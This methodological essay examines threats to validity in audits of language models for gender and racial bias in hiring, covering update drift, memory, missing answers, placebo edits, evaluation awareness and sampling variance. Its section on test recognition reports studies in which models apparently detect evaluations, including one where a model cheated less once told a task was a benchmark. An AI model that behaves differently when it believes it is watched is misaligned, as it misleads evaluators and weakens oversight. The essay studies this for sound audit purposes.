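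## Internal validity: ruling out other causes of a difference

Even a well-chosen outcome can differ between women and men for reasons unrelated to the cue. To rule those reasons out, auditors need an exact definition of the effect they are looking for. For one profile, the effect is the model's expected answer with one cue minus its expected answer with the other, where the expected answer is the average over an unlimited number of runs. For the whole audit, it is the average of these differences:

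effect = average over profiles of (expected answer with cue A − expected answer with cue B)

Keita and colleagues estimate this quantity for salaries and give every candidate equal weight. In the audit of GPT-5, the answer could be the number of relational adjectives in a reply. There were 27 in the 36 replies to women's profiles (0.75 per reply) and 11 in the 36 replies to men's (0.31 per reply). The estimated effect of writing "Female" instead of "Male" is 0.44 relational adjectives per reply, if nothing else differed.

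Nobody can measure this effect for a single human employer, because an employer who has judged an application will remember it when it comes back under another name. A language model normally keeps nothing from one session to the next, so an auditor can submit both versions of a profile as often as necessary. The comparison is almost direct, because the observed averages differ from the expected answers only by the random error that comes from a limited number of runs.

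### Classical threats in a new form

Methodologists compiled the standard list of threats to internal validity for experiments with people. Most of these threats also apply to language models, but in a different form.

| Threat | In an experiment with people | In an audit of a model |
|---|---|---|
| History | An outside event changes behaviour during the study | The developer changes the model or the service around it |
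| Maturation | Participants grow tired or gain experience | Disappears, because answering prompts does not alter the model |
| Testing | One test affects the answers to the next | Earlier messages or a memory feature affect later replies |
| Instrumentation | The measuring tool or standard changes | Coders, scripts or scoring models change during the study |
| Selection | The groups differ from the start | Disappears with matched profiles, but returns if the groups receive different ones |
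| Drop-out | More people leave one group than the other | Refusals or unreadable answers are more common for one group |

Instrumentation is not a problem for the audit of GPT-5, because the team coded each distinct adjective only once. The other threats depend on how the team submitted the prompts.

### Updates during data collection

Ullasci and colleagues collected their data in August and September 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* show how much the service changed in those two months.

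| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August | GPT-5 begins to reach users |
| 12 August | Users can choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" |
| 15 August | GPT-5's default personality becomes warmer |
| 17 September | GPT-5 Thinking gets a new default thinking time |

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the system chooses between a quick answer and longer reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this switch had failed for part of 7 August and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A fault that happened to coincide with the women's profiles would be a rival cause of a difference, whereas if the word "Female" itself led the system to choose a quick answer more often, that would be part of the cue's effect on ChatGPT.

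The change on 15 August matters most here, because the audit counted warm adjectives. OpenAI called the change subtle and gave examples such as "Good question", so it may not have affected the descriptions of job-seekers. But if an update had raised the share of relational adjectives from 10 to 25 per cent for women and men alike, the audit's result, based on 108 adjectives for each gender, would have depended on the order of the runs.

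| Order of the runs | Relational adjectives, women | Relational adjectives, men |
|---|---|---|
| All men's prompts before the update, all women's after | 27 | 11 |
| Half of each gender's prompts before, half after | 19 | 19 |

The first row matches the real counts, although gender has no effect in this example. Nothing suggests that the team worked in that order, and such a large change is unlikely. But Ullasci and colleagues report only the two months, not the date or order of individual runs, so readers cannot rule out a milder version of this problem.

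The variability of GPT-5's output, which the team also counts as an internal threat, only adds noise if it is random and affects both groups alike, and that noise shrinks as the number of runs grows. Drift, a change in the model's behaviour over time, adds bias if it coincides with gender, and more runs do not remove it. Ten times as many runs in the order of the first row would give about 270 relational adjectives for women and 108 for men, and the p-value would be far smaller even though the effect does not exist.

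Keita and colleagues had this problem in their salary audit because they generated some groups' answers later than others. For example, DeepSeek's answers for Arab women came from a second run, and Llama's two largest gaps in the senior role were for groups with answers from later runs. The team marked all such results and repeated the analysis without them. Men's versions still had the higher average salary in all 56 remaining combinations of model, role and group, so later runs cannot explain the overall gap.

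The simplest protection is to submit the two versions of a profile one after the other, in random order, and record the time. An auditor can also send the same prompt every day to see whether the answers change. Researchers who use a model's API can often request a dated version, as Keita and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini for a small test of repeated prompts. The ChatGPT web page did not guarantee a fixed version.

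An auditor cannot rely on the developer's announcements to learn of every model change during a study. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI unintentionally shortened one of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 in January 2026 and did not restore it until 4 February. An auditor working in those weeks would have had no notice of the change. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT later in February, so nobody can now repeat the Italian study there, where the team ran it.

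### Accounts, memory and earlier messages

Chat services usually add hidden instructions from the developer, known as a system prompt, to what the user types. OpenAI changed GPT-5.2's personality this way in January 2026. A system prompt that is the same for everyone cannot by itself create a difference between women and men, but it may make the effect of a cue larger or smaller, which limits how far a result from one service applies to the same model used elsewhere.

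Personalization is a greater concern. The Italian team must have used at least one account, because signed-out visitors did not get GPT-5 until 22 October 2025, according to OpenAI. An account can store facts about its user and draw on past conversations. In Europe, the use of past conversations was off by default, and the team reports using default settings, so past conversations should not have affected the answers. Stored facts could still have affected them, but would bias the comparison only if they affected women's and men's profiles differently, for example if two researchers had divided the profiles by gender and used separate accounts.

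Earlier messages in the same chat could have mattered more. Ullasci and colleagues describe three "distinct trials" for each profile but do not report whether each trial began in a new chat. In one long conversation, GPT-5's input would have included the earlier profiles and its own replies. It might have repeated "empathetic" because it had just used the word for a similar woman, or avoided it to vary its wording. A sequence of nearly identical profiles would also make gender stand out as one of the few entries that changed. The difference would then depend partly on the sequence, but the causal effect of interest is defined for each profile on its own. Starting a new chat for every run, with memory turned off, removes the problem.

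### Missing answers

Some replies contain no usable answer because the model refuses, adds conditions or ignores the required format. How often this happens varies by model. In their study of models that judge software, Zhao and colleagues got a readable verdict from one small model on about 99 per cent of inputs and from another on about 44 per cent.

Missing answers can create an apparent difference in acceptance rates where none exists. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of candidates, each a man and a woman, and accepts both in 60 pairs and rejects both in 40. For 20 of the rejected women, it writes a long apology that the auditor's script cannot read. Among the readable answers, the acceptance rate is 75 per cent for women (60 of 80) but only 60 per cent for men (60 of 100).

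Dropping both members of an incomplete pair corrects the error in this example, because 60 of the 80 remaining men are also accepted. Keita and colleagues use this rule. The rule does not always work, because a model's answers vary between runs. If a woman's rejection is more likely to be unreadable than her acceptance, the complete pairs will still contain too few rejections of women. Auditors should report the number of missing answers for each group and recalculate the result under extreme assumptions about those answers. In the example, the women's true acceptance rate is between 60 and 80 per cent, so equal treatment remains possible.

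The rule for reading answers can also change the size of an effect. In the follow-up by Keita and colleagues, about one in nine of Llama's answers in the senior role gave a salary followed by a justification that the length limit cut off. The team accepted the leading number in 229 such answers and found that a man's name, honorific and pronouns raised the salary by $1,731. Under the stricter rule from the main study, only 254 of the 300 résumés remained and the estimate rose to $2,335. Both estimates were significant and in the same direction.

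The audit of GPT-5 has no visibly missing data. Its 72 replies supplied three adjectives each, 216 in total. But it is unclear whether the team resubmitted any prompts after an unusable reply.

### Position, labels and pieces of names

When a prompt contains several candidates, their order can affect the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank four applications at a time. First-listed candidates gained 0.11 rank positions on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). This gain was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome. The difference between these two figures is too uncertain to show that position had a larger effect than demographics, but its effect was at least about as large as any demographic effect they found.

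Position did not distort the comparison of racial groups, because each group appeared equally often in each position and at each level of quality. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first would have found a small preference for White candidates even if the model had no racial preference.

Balancing the order of profiles is not enough if another feature changes with their position. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), one version of a ranking system did well when the right résumé came first, largely because the first résumé always had the label "A" and the model favoured that label. The researchers found this by shuffling the labels. Order and label effects do not affect the audit of GPT-5, which put one profile in each prompt.

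Names can differ in how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model splits them into, a difference that people do not notice. A common name may be one token, while a rare name may be several. Of the 60 names in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), 44 split into more than one piece. If the names for one group split more often, a difference in results may come from their rarity in the model's training text and not from an association with race. Applicants with rare names are no better off in that case, but the explanation and the remedy change. Auditors can check for this by comparing names that are equally common or have the same number of tokens. "Female" and "Male" are both common words, so tokens are unlikely to explain the results for the adjectives in the Italian study.

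### When two groups receive different applications

Matched profiles prevent selection effects only if every group receives the same ones. Vohra and Ravikiran found that part of their own audit did not meet this condition. In the main experiment, they combined each of 12 job applications with all 40 names. They then reworded the instructions in two ways and tested each wording on a smaller set of combinations. Under the reworded instructions, Black names appeared to be rated 0.32 points lower than White names on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.42 points.

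The cause was how Vohra and Ravikiran had assigned names to applications. Suppose an auditor pairs a list of 12 applications with a list of 40 names in order, restarting each list when it runs out. Both numbers are divisible by four, so the first application is paired only with the first name, the fifth, the ninth and so on. If the list of names also rotates through four racial groups, all of that application's names come from one group. Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule had a similar flaw and gave Black names weaker applications. The table shows the average ratings, and the last column shows the difference in quality between the two groups' applications, based on ratings in the main experiment.

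| Instructions | Black names | White names | Difference | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| First rewording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Second rewording | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| First rewording, names redistributed | 3.23 | 3.17 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Second rewording, names redistributed | 3.27 | 3.24 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

The weaker applications account for almost all of the difference. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications under the old and new instructions, the difference shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. New runs, in which every application had the same number of names from each group, confirmed that the rewording had no detectable effect.

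A larger sample or a stricter significance test would not have caught this error, because the difference in ratings was real. An auditor can catch it by comparing the content of the groups' profiles in every subset they analyse separately. The 24 Italian profiles pass this check except for the three pairs in which the man is a year older.

### Placebo edits

Even when only the name changes, the model may be reacting to the change in text rather than to what the name signals. Auditors can test this with a placebo edit, which changes a detail irrelevant to both merit and group membership. If the placebo edit changes the output as much as the name change does, the name's effect is not by itself evidence of bias against a group.

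*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the ranking study by Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, compared several edits to résumés. Some edits replaced names with similarly common names from the same group, such as one White woman's name with another. Others replaced line breaks with spaces or introduced ten typing errors. As in the first version, the study measured how often a résumé fell out of the top group.

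Replacing a name with one from the same group disrupted the rankings about as much as replacing it with one from a different group. Spacing and typing errors generally had less effect, but spacing errors alone displaced 28 per cent of the leading generated résumés on average. With one system, from Mistral, they displaced 73 per cent of the top five. The ranking systems were therefore unstable in general, and most of the disruption from changing a name is not evidence of a response to race or gender. The test covered only systems that rank résumés by similarity, so it does not establish that chat models are equally fragile.

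Measuring only how far scores move when names are replaced can't show that a system is free of bias, because the measure ignores direction. Suppose replacing one woman's name with another raises half the scores by 3 points and lowers the other half by 3, so the average change is zero. If replacing women's names with men's raises every score by 3 points, the scores move just as far, but men gain an advantage. Direction mattered for Mistral's system, where changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63 per cent of the top five generated résumés, while the opposite change removed 28 per cent. An auditor should therefore compare the average change, with its sign, as well as the amount of movement.

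Placebo comparisons have given different results in other audits. *Compared to What?* (2026) repeated a study of racial differences in models' advice on pain treatment. Five differences were significant, but for four of them the matching baseline comparison was also significant. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), by contrast, adding "Black" to a text raised a score of the models' accuracy by 0.102 on average and adding "White" raised it by 0.025, while adding the neutral word "standing" lowered it by 0.008, so an extra word could not by itself explain the effect of "Black". When both the cue and the placebo have an effect, the right test is whether the two effects differ, because a model can be both sensitive to wording and biased.

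Comparing a cue with placebo edits can miss a real bias if the threshold is too high. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses a good placebo, 20 random word substitutions per case, each with the same number of tokens as the cue. But it requires the cue to have a larger effect than the average random edit in more than 55 per cent of cases, and a case can count only if the cue reverses the decision. A bias that reversed 10 per cent of decisions would therefore fail the test even if the random edits reversed none.

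A suitable placebo is also hard to find. Typing errors can be relevant to merit, because a recruiter may reasonably mark down a careless application. *Token-Level Diagnostics* swaps Harvard for Stanford but warns that institutions can have social associations of their own. Another name from the same group is usually a better choice. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room decisions, replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" while the patient stays female, and in a separate test changes the patient's gender but keeps the name. The baseline should also come from the same set-up as the main runs. *EQUITRIAGE* measured random variation through one hosting service but ran the main test of the same model through another, so part of any difference could come from the host.

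Ullasci and colleagues had no placebo, but they could easily have added one by replacing "Graduated" with "University graduate" in half of the runs for each gender and comparing the average number of relational adjectives per reply. If that edit had shifted the average by close to 0.44, the difference between women and men would be much weaker evidence of a gender stereotype.

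## When the model recognises that it is being tested

A correspondence audit works only while employers do not know about it. An employer who received four applications on the same morning, identical except for the names, would probably suspect a test and take care to treat all four alike. Her replies would then show how she behaves when someone is checking. Auditors of language models often put such a set of applications into a single prompt. Models' training text probably includes published tests of bias, so a model may have learned which answer such a prompt is supposed to get.

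Psychologists have long had this problem with human participants. In 1933, Rosenzweig suggested that participants may guess what an experimenter is studying and try to provide the results the experimenter wants. Orne later showed that an experiment can contain cues, which he called demand characteristics, about the expected behaviour.

### Where the threat belongs

Sjøberg and Bergersen class hypothesis guessing as a threat to internal validity. They note that Cook and Campbell's 2002 textbook with Shadish, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, no longer lists it as a threat to construct validity. However, the book still includes it among those threats under another name, "reactivity to the experimental situation", and begins the explanation with Rosenzweig's point that participants may guess the hypothesis. Conjointly's online textbook, *Research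 Methods Knowledge Base*, still uses the old label under construct validity.

Shadish and colleagues argue that participants' perceptions of the situation are "part of the treatment construct actually tested". In an audit, a researcher may therefore believe she has tested the effect of a Black woman's name when she has tested the effect of that name in a prompt that looks like a fairness test. This hardly threatens internal validity, because the prompts still differ only in the cue. Even if "Aisha" led a model to treat the prompt as a test and "Emily" did not, the name would still have caused the difference in scores, though not through a bias for or against Black applicants.

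Test recognition is better seen as a threat to external validity when a claim is correct for the test but someone extends it to ordinary use. For example, it may be true that a model ranks identical applications equally on the prompts an auditor tried. An employer extends that claim if they conclude that the model will also be fair when applications differ and nothing suggests a test.

### Three premises

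Test recognition makes an audit misstate a model's behaviour in use if three things are true:

1. The model recognizes the prompt as a test of fairness.
2. Recognition changes the gap between groups. If it merely raised every candidate's score by five points, the gap would stay the same.
3. The model does not take real applications for a test as well.

There is good evidence that models can identify some audit prompts, but much weaker evidence that this changes the gap. The bias experiments described below used only invented material, so they cannot show how often a model would mistake real applications for a test.

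### What models say a prompt was for

Vohra and Ravikiran compared obvious tests with disguised ones. In an obvious test, the model ranks four copies of one application under names from four racial groups. In a disguised test, the four applications differ in quality, and the names rotate from prompt to prompt. The table shows a simple rotation.

| Prompt | Strongest application | Second | Third | Weakest application |
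|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| 2 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| 3 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |
| 4 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |

No single prompt contains a matched pair, but across the four prompts each application appears once with each group, so the groups' average ranks are comparable.

Vohra and Ravikiran also built two kinds of control. In one, the applications were copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, with all four names from the same group. In the other, a placebo, the applications differed in quality as in the disguised test, but again all the names came from one group.

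To measure recognition, they showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. They adapted this method from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham and colleagues. The options were routine processing, a test of decision quality, a test of fairness or demographic bias, synthetic data generation, and "cannot determine". In a later round, the models answered in their own words, and they used a keyword rule to find answers that mentioned a fairness or bias test.

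| What the model had seen | Chose "fairness test" from the list (%) | Mentioned it unprompted (%) | Sets ranked as a tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, four racial groups | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Copies, one group, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Different applications, four racial groups (disguised) | 70 | 2 | 0 |
| Different applications, one group (placebo) | 74 | 5 | 0 |
| A single application | 50 | 0 | n/a |

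In the multiple-choice question, models identified the disguised test as a fairness test 70 per cent of the time, but they gave the same answer for 74 per cent of the placebos, which contained no comparison between groups. The multiple-choice answers alone therefore don't show that the disguise failed. The list of options had suggested the idea of a fairness test, and without it models almost never mentioned one. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the unprompted rate as a lower bound on recognition and the multiple-choice rate as an upper bound, which gives a range of 2 to 70 per cent for the disguised test. Models also vary widely in how often they pick the fairness option. For single applications, the rate ranged from 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

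A recognition rate therefore means little without the rate for a matching placebo. Judged that way, the models did not detect the racial comparison even in the obvious test, because they called the copies with different hobbies a fairness test just as often. They seem to have reacted to the repeated text. (The answer is not absurd, since an auditor might well test whether a model is biased against a neighbourhood.)

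Neither question can establish that a model was thinking about a test when it ranked the candidates, because both came afterwards and prompted the model to consider the purpose of the request. In the main experiment, the models had to reply with numbers only, and four of the five ran with reasoning switched off, so those four could not write out any reasoning before answering.

### Why the ties prove little

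The models ranked the four candidates equally in every obvious test, but they also did so in every set where only a hobby or neighbourhood differed and they had no racial preference to hide. The equal rankings therefore don't show that the models noticed the test and hid their preferences.

A simpler explanation is that the instructions allowed equal ranks "if applications warrant equal priority", and identical applications do warrant it. A model that did not recognise the test should give the same answer.

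As Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge, their data cannot show whether recognition contributed to the ties. Every set of copies ended in a tie, but recognition and identical content always occurred together. To separate the two, an auditor would need copies that a model does not recognise as a test, or differing applications that it does recognise as one. A tie between copies also cannot show whether a model would favour one group when the applications differ, so their estimates of racial gaps in ranking come entirely from the disguised sets.

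Those sets showed no evidence of a hidden bias either, since no planned comparison between groups was significant after correction. If the models were concealing a racial preference in the obvious tests, it should have appeared in the disguised ones, unless it was too small to detect.

### Larger gaps under disguise

The best evidence that disguising the test matters comes from a study of charitable aid. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. In the obvious version, the appeals in a prompt were identical except for names such as Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. In the disguised version, each person also had a different story.

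| Names varied by | Equal splits, obvious (%) | Equal splits, disguised (%) | Average gap, obvious | Average gap, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 2 | $36 | $121 |
| Gender | 100 | 28 | $25 | $102 |

The percentages are for the median model. Grok 4.20, the main exception, split the money equally in only about a third of the obvious racial comparisons. When Lukk asked for a strict ranking instead, some models broke the required format by giving tied ranks. This happened in 6.8 per cent of the obvious racial comparisons and 0.06 per cent of the disguised ones.

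Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the audit and given the socially desirable answer. He also suggests that the prompts may simply resemble bias tests in the training text, or that the models may have split the money equally because that is the right thing to do when the appeals are the same. He argues that the splitting is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally between people whose appeals differed only in the cause of their need. But the cause of someone's need is a plausible reason to give more or less. Vohra and Ravikiran's hobby control is the fairer comparison because a hobby is not a plausible reason to favour someone. It produced ties every time, although in a ranking task that allowed them.

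The dollar gaps are also absolute values, so chance variation can increase their average even when there is no bias. If two unbiased models happen to show gaps of $100 in favour of White claimants and $100 against them, the average gap is zero but the average absolute gap is $100. Equal splitting removes this noise and different stories bring it back, so some of the increase from $36 to $121 could occur without any bias. A disguised placebo, with all the names from one group, would show how much of the increase is due to noise.

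The contrast between the obvious and disguised versions is smaller on a measure that keeps the direction of the gap. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated Lukk's rankings and found that Asian claimants came 0.050 positions behind White claimants in the obvious version and 0.075 behind in the disguised one. The ranking gap was thus one and a half times as large in the disguised version, whereas the dollar gap for race more than tripled. Even a gap of $121 is only about 5 per cent of the average award of $2,500.

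### Wording that resembles a test

A prompt's wording can also make it resemble a bias test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models sentences about people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair, and measured how likely the models were to continue with "he", "she" or "they". They then made the prompts more test-like by adding an instruction, mentioning gender, or doing both. For example, one prompt asked for the word that came to mind, and another asked for the "gendered pronoun".

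In most of the models, about half of the probability moved from one pronoun to another. "They" became more likely and "he" less likely. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, the measured bias shifted and sometimes reversed.

This is direct evidence that test-like wording changes answers, but not that models change their answers because they recognise a test. Replacing "word" with "gendered pronoun" changes what the prompt asks as well as how much it looks like a test. Gao and Kreiss see no need to assume that the models are aware of being tested. A model could learn that text resembling a bias test tends to contain neutral pronouns, just as it learns any other pattern. The problem for an auditor is the same either way, because the answers to test-like prompts do not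 carry over to ordinary ones.

The prompt in the audit of GPT-5 has both features, an instruction and a line stating the person's gender. But it contains only one candidate, and in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment no model spontaneously described a single application as a fairness test. If GPT-5 recognized the test and tried to appear fair, that might help explain why the suggested jobs and industries did not differ significantly between women and men. It would not easily explain why the adjectives differed, because a model trying to appear fair should have described women and men in more similar words.

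### Telling a model that it is being tested

Researchers can examine the effect of recognition more directly by announcing the test in some runs and not in others. The clearest examples come from tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that telling OpenAI's agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their success in safety tests. Telling the agents what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions. All six models in the study also did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, so recognising a test does not always improve a model's results.

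Newer models may respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. The result comes from a single task, and the author calls it very tentative.

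Hsu and Arnesen report that models in safety tests of agents often state that they are being evaluated and speculate about the test's objective. These tests differ from bias audits, so the finding is a poor guide to how often a model recognizes a hiring prompt as a test. The results also suggest that a model's general suspicion of being tested may matter less than its belief about what the test measures.

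Auditors could use this method by adding "This is a test of fairness" to half of their runs while keeping the applications the same. If the gap between groups shrank, that would be evidence that recognising the test affects the gap, although the sentence might also act as an instruction to be fair. If the gap stayed the same, the model might already have recognised the test without the sentence. The comparison is therefore most informative with prompts that models rarely identify as tests on their own, such as single applications or disguised sets.

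### Making an audit harder to recognize

Shadish and colleagues list remedies for human participants, including hiding the hypothesis, giving a false one and measuring the outcome outside the experiment. They call these remedies partial at best, because nobody can stop participants from forming their own theories. Gao and Kreiss suggest filler items (questions unrelated to the hypothesis) and a wider variety of prompts. Presenting one candidate at a time is the easiest precaution. Realistic details about the employer may also help, although they also change the decision itself.

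Disguised sets suit tasks in which the model has to compare candidates, but they need far more data than copies with different names because differences in quality between the applications balance out only over many prompts. With 150 disguised sets of hiring applications, Vohra and Ravikiran could only place Black candidates' average rank between 0.09 positions worse and 0.13 positions better than White candidates'. They needed 750 sets to narrow that range to between 0.04 worse and 0.06 better.

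## Sampling randomness and the strength of statistical conclusions

Vohra and Ravikiran used 750 disguised sets and could still only give a range for the racial gap, because chance affects every audit. Some of the variation comes from the choice of profiles, since a different dozen graduates might have drawn different answers. The rest comes from the model, which can answer the same prompt differently each time.

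Random variation can hide a real difference or produce an apparent one that would not replicate. It therefore mainly threatens conclusion validity, the category that Ullasci and colleagues leave out. They don't consider how large a difference must be to be detectable with 72 replies, or whether the 216 adjectives are independent observations.

### How a model draws its words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

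probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score of j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of token. A low temperature gives the most likely token nearly all the probability, and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with four possible tokens.

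| Temperature | Token with score 2.5 | Score 1.35 | Score 1.0 | Score −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 26% | 21% | 8% |

The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then scores the possible next tokens based on the longer text, so one different word early in a reply can change everything after it.

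At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Many auditors choose this setting hoping to get one fixed answer per prompt.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

A model running on a provider's servers can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

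A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. This shifts the tokens' scores very slightly, and when two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one comes first. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no auditor can see or control.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tests one prompt on a small model, Qwen3-8B, comparing the answer when the prompt is run alone with the answers in batches of several sizes. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer changed at the 58th token, while batches of 32 and 128 gave the original answer. A test of one prompt cannot establish how often this happens. Models that reason at length before answering are especially prone to such changes, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*,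 because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

Providers could prevent the problem with software that gives identical answers regardless of the batch, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that its version runs about 34 per cent slower on average. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that users cannot control the temperature of some models, since OpenAI's reasoning models, including the GPT-5 family, do not support the setting and DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a value but ignores it.

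Gao and colleagues call the decisions in their audit deterministic because they set the temperature to 0, but, as Vohra and Ravikiran warn, "Temperature 0 is not determinism". Any remaining randomness probably has little effect on the average gaps that Gao and colleagues report, since a few random changes among 24,000 pairs should favour each group about equally often.

A more serious drawback of temperature 0 is that it changes what the audit measures. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model outputs "yes" for a male profile 95 per cent of the time and for the matching female profile 75 per cent of the time. At temperature 0 it outputs "yes" for both, so the 20-point gap disappears. If the probabilities were 51 and 49 per cent instead, temperature 0 would turn a 2-point gap into a 100-point gap. Auditors who want to know how applicants will fare should use the same setting as employers and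 repeat the runs.

### More profiles or more runs

How much repetition helps depends on where the variation comes from. The between-profile variance measures how much the model's expected answer differs from one profile to another. The within-profile variance measures how much its answers to the same profile differ between runs. With P profiles in a group and R runs of each:

variance of the group's mean = between-profile variance / P + within-profile variance / (P × R)

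The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed mean and the true one. Suppose a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model suggests a job in sales, occurs half the time. Its total variance is then 0.25, which in this example consists of 0.15 between profiles and 0.10 within profiles. Twelve profiles with three runs each give the mean a variance of 0.15/12 + 0.10/36 = 0.0153 and a standard error of 0.124.

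| Profiles | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 0.124 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.112 |
| 36 | 1 | 36 | 0.083 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 0.046 |

Going from three runs per profile to a hundred barely helps, because repetition reduces only the second term. Spreading the original 36 runs over 36 different profiles helps much more.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem and prompt. For the median model, no number of repeated runs would narrow the confidence interval by more than 14 per cent, because the models usually solved a problem in all five runs or in none. In the example above, the limit is 23 per cent. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3. Suggestions of jobs or adjectives also probably vary more between runs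 than solutions to programming problems, so auditors should measure their own variances.

The formula treats the profiles as a sample from a larger population. If a claim covers only the 12 profiles in the study, the first term drops out, and more runs keep improving the estimate.

Matching also makes repetition more useful. A base profile well suited to sales raises the chance of a sales job for both the woman and the man, so this variation cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. What remains is the variation in the effect of gender itself:

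variance of the difference = variance of the effect between profiles / P + 2 × within-profile variance / (P × R)

If gender has the same effect on every profile, the first term is zero, and going from three runs to a hundred cuts the standard error of the difference from 0.075 to 0.013. If the effect varies between profiles with a variance of 0.03, the same extra runs only cut it from 0.090 to 0.052, and adding profiles becomes worthwhile again.

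Money matters too, since a carefully written profile costs more than a run. For the mean of one group, Zhou and colleagues give the most efficient number of runs as

R = √(within-profile variance / between-profile variance × cost of a profile / cost of a run)

With the variances above and a profile that costs 20 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per profile is between three and four. The Italian team's three runs were therefore a sensible choice, and the small number of profiles was the bigger weakness. Any such audit needs at least two runs per profile to separate the variance between profiles from the variance between runs of the same profile.

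Close agreement between runs can make an audit look more reliable than it is. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of language learners' answers. Agreement between repeated runs was at least 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but disagreements between models about particular answers accounted for more of the variance than differences between runs. An auditor who only repeated the runs would have missed the larger source of error.

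### Nine adjectives from one profile

The chi-squared test on the adjectives assumes that all 216 are independent, but they come from 24 profiles, with nine adjectives each (three from each of three runs). If GPT-5 calls a candidate "supportive" in the first run, it may well do so again in the second, and the repeated word adds little new evidence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that treating a model's responses as independent inflates the risk of false positives, and recommends planning a study around the number of independent units instead of the number of responses.

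The size of the problem depends on the intra-profile correlation, r, which measures how much more alike two adjectives from the same profile are than two from different profiles. A rough correction divides chi-squared by 1 + 8r, since each profile has nine adjectives. If r were 1, all nine would fall into the same category, the divisor would be 9, and the 216 adjectives would carry only as much information as 24 independent ones.

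The table applies the correction to the team's five categories and to the four-category version, which merges strategic and organizational words.

| Assumed r | Divisor | Chi-squared, four categories | p-value | Chi-squared, five categories | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.0008 | 17.2 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 0.03 | 9.6 | 0.049 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 0.18 | 5.1 | 0.28 |

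The study's one significant result becomes borderline under the team's own categories at a correlation of only 0.1, and at 0.3 it is no longer significant in either version.

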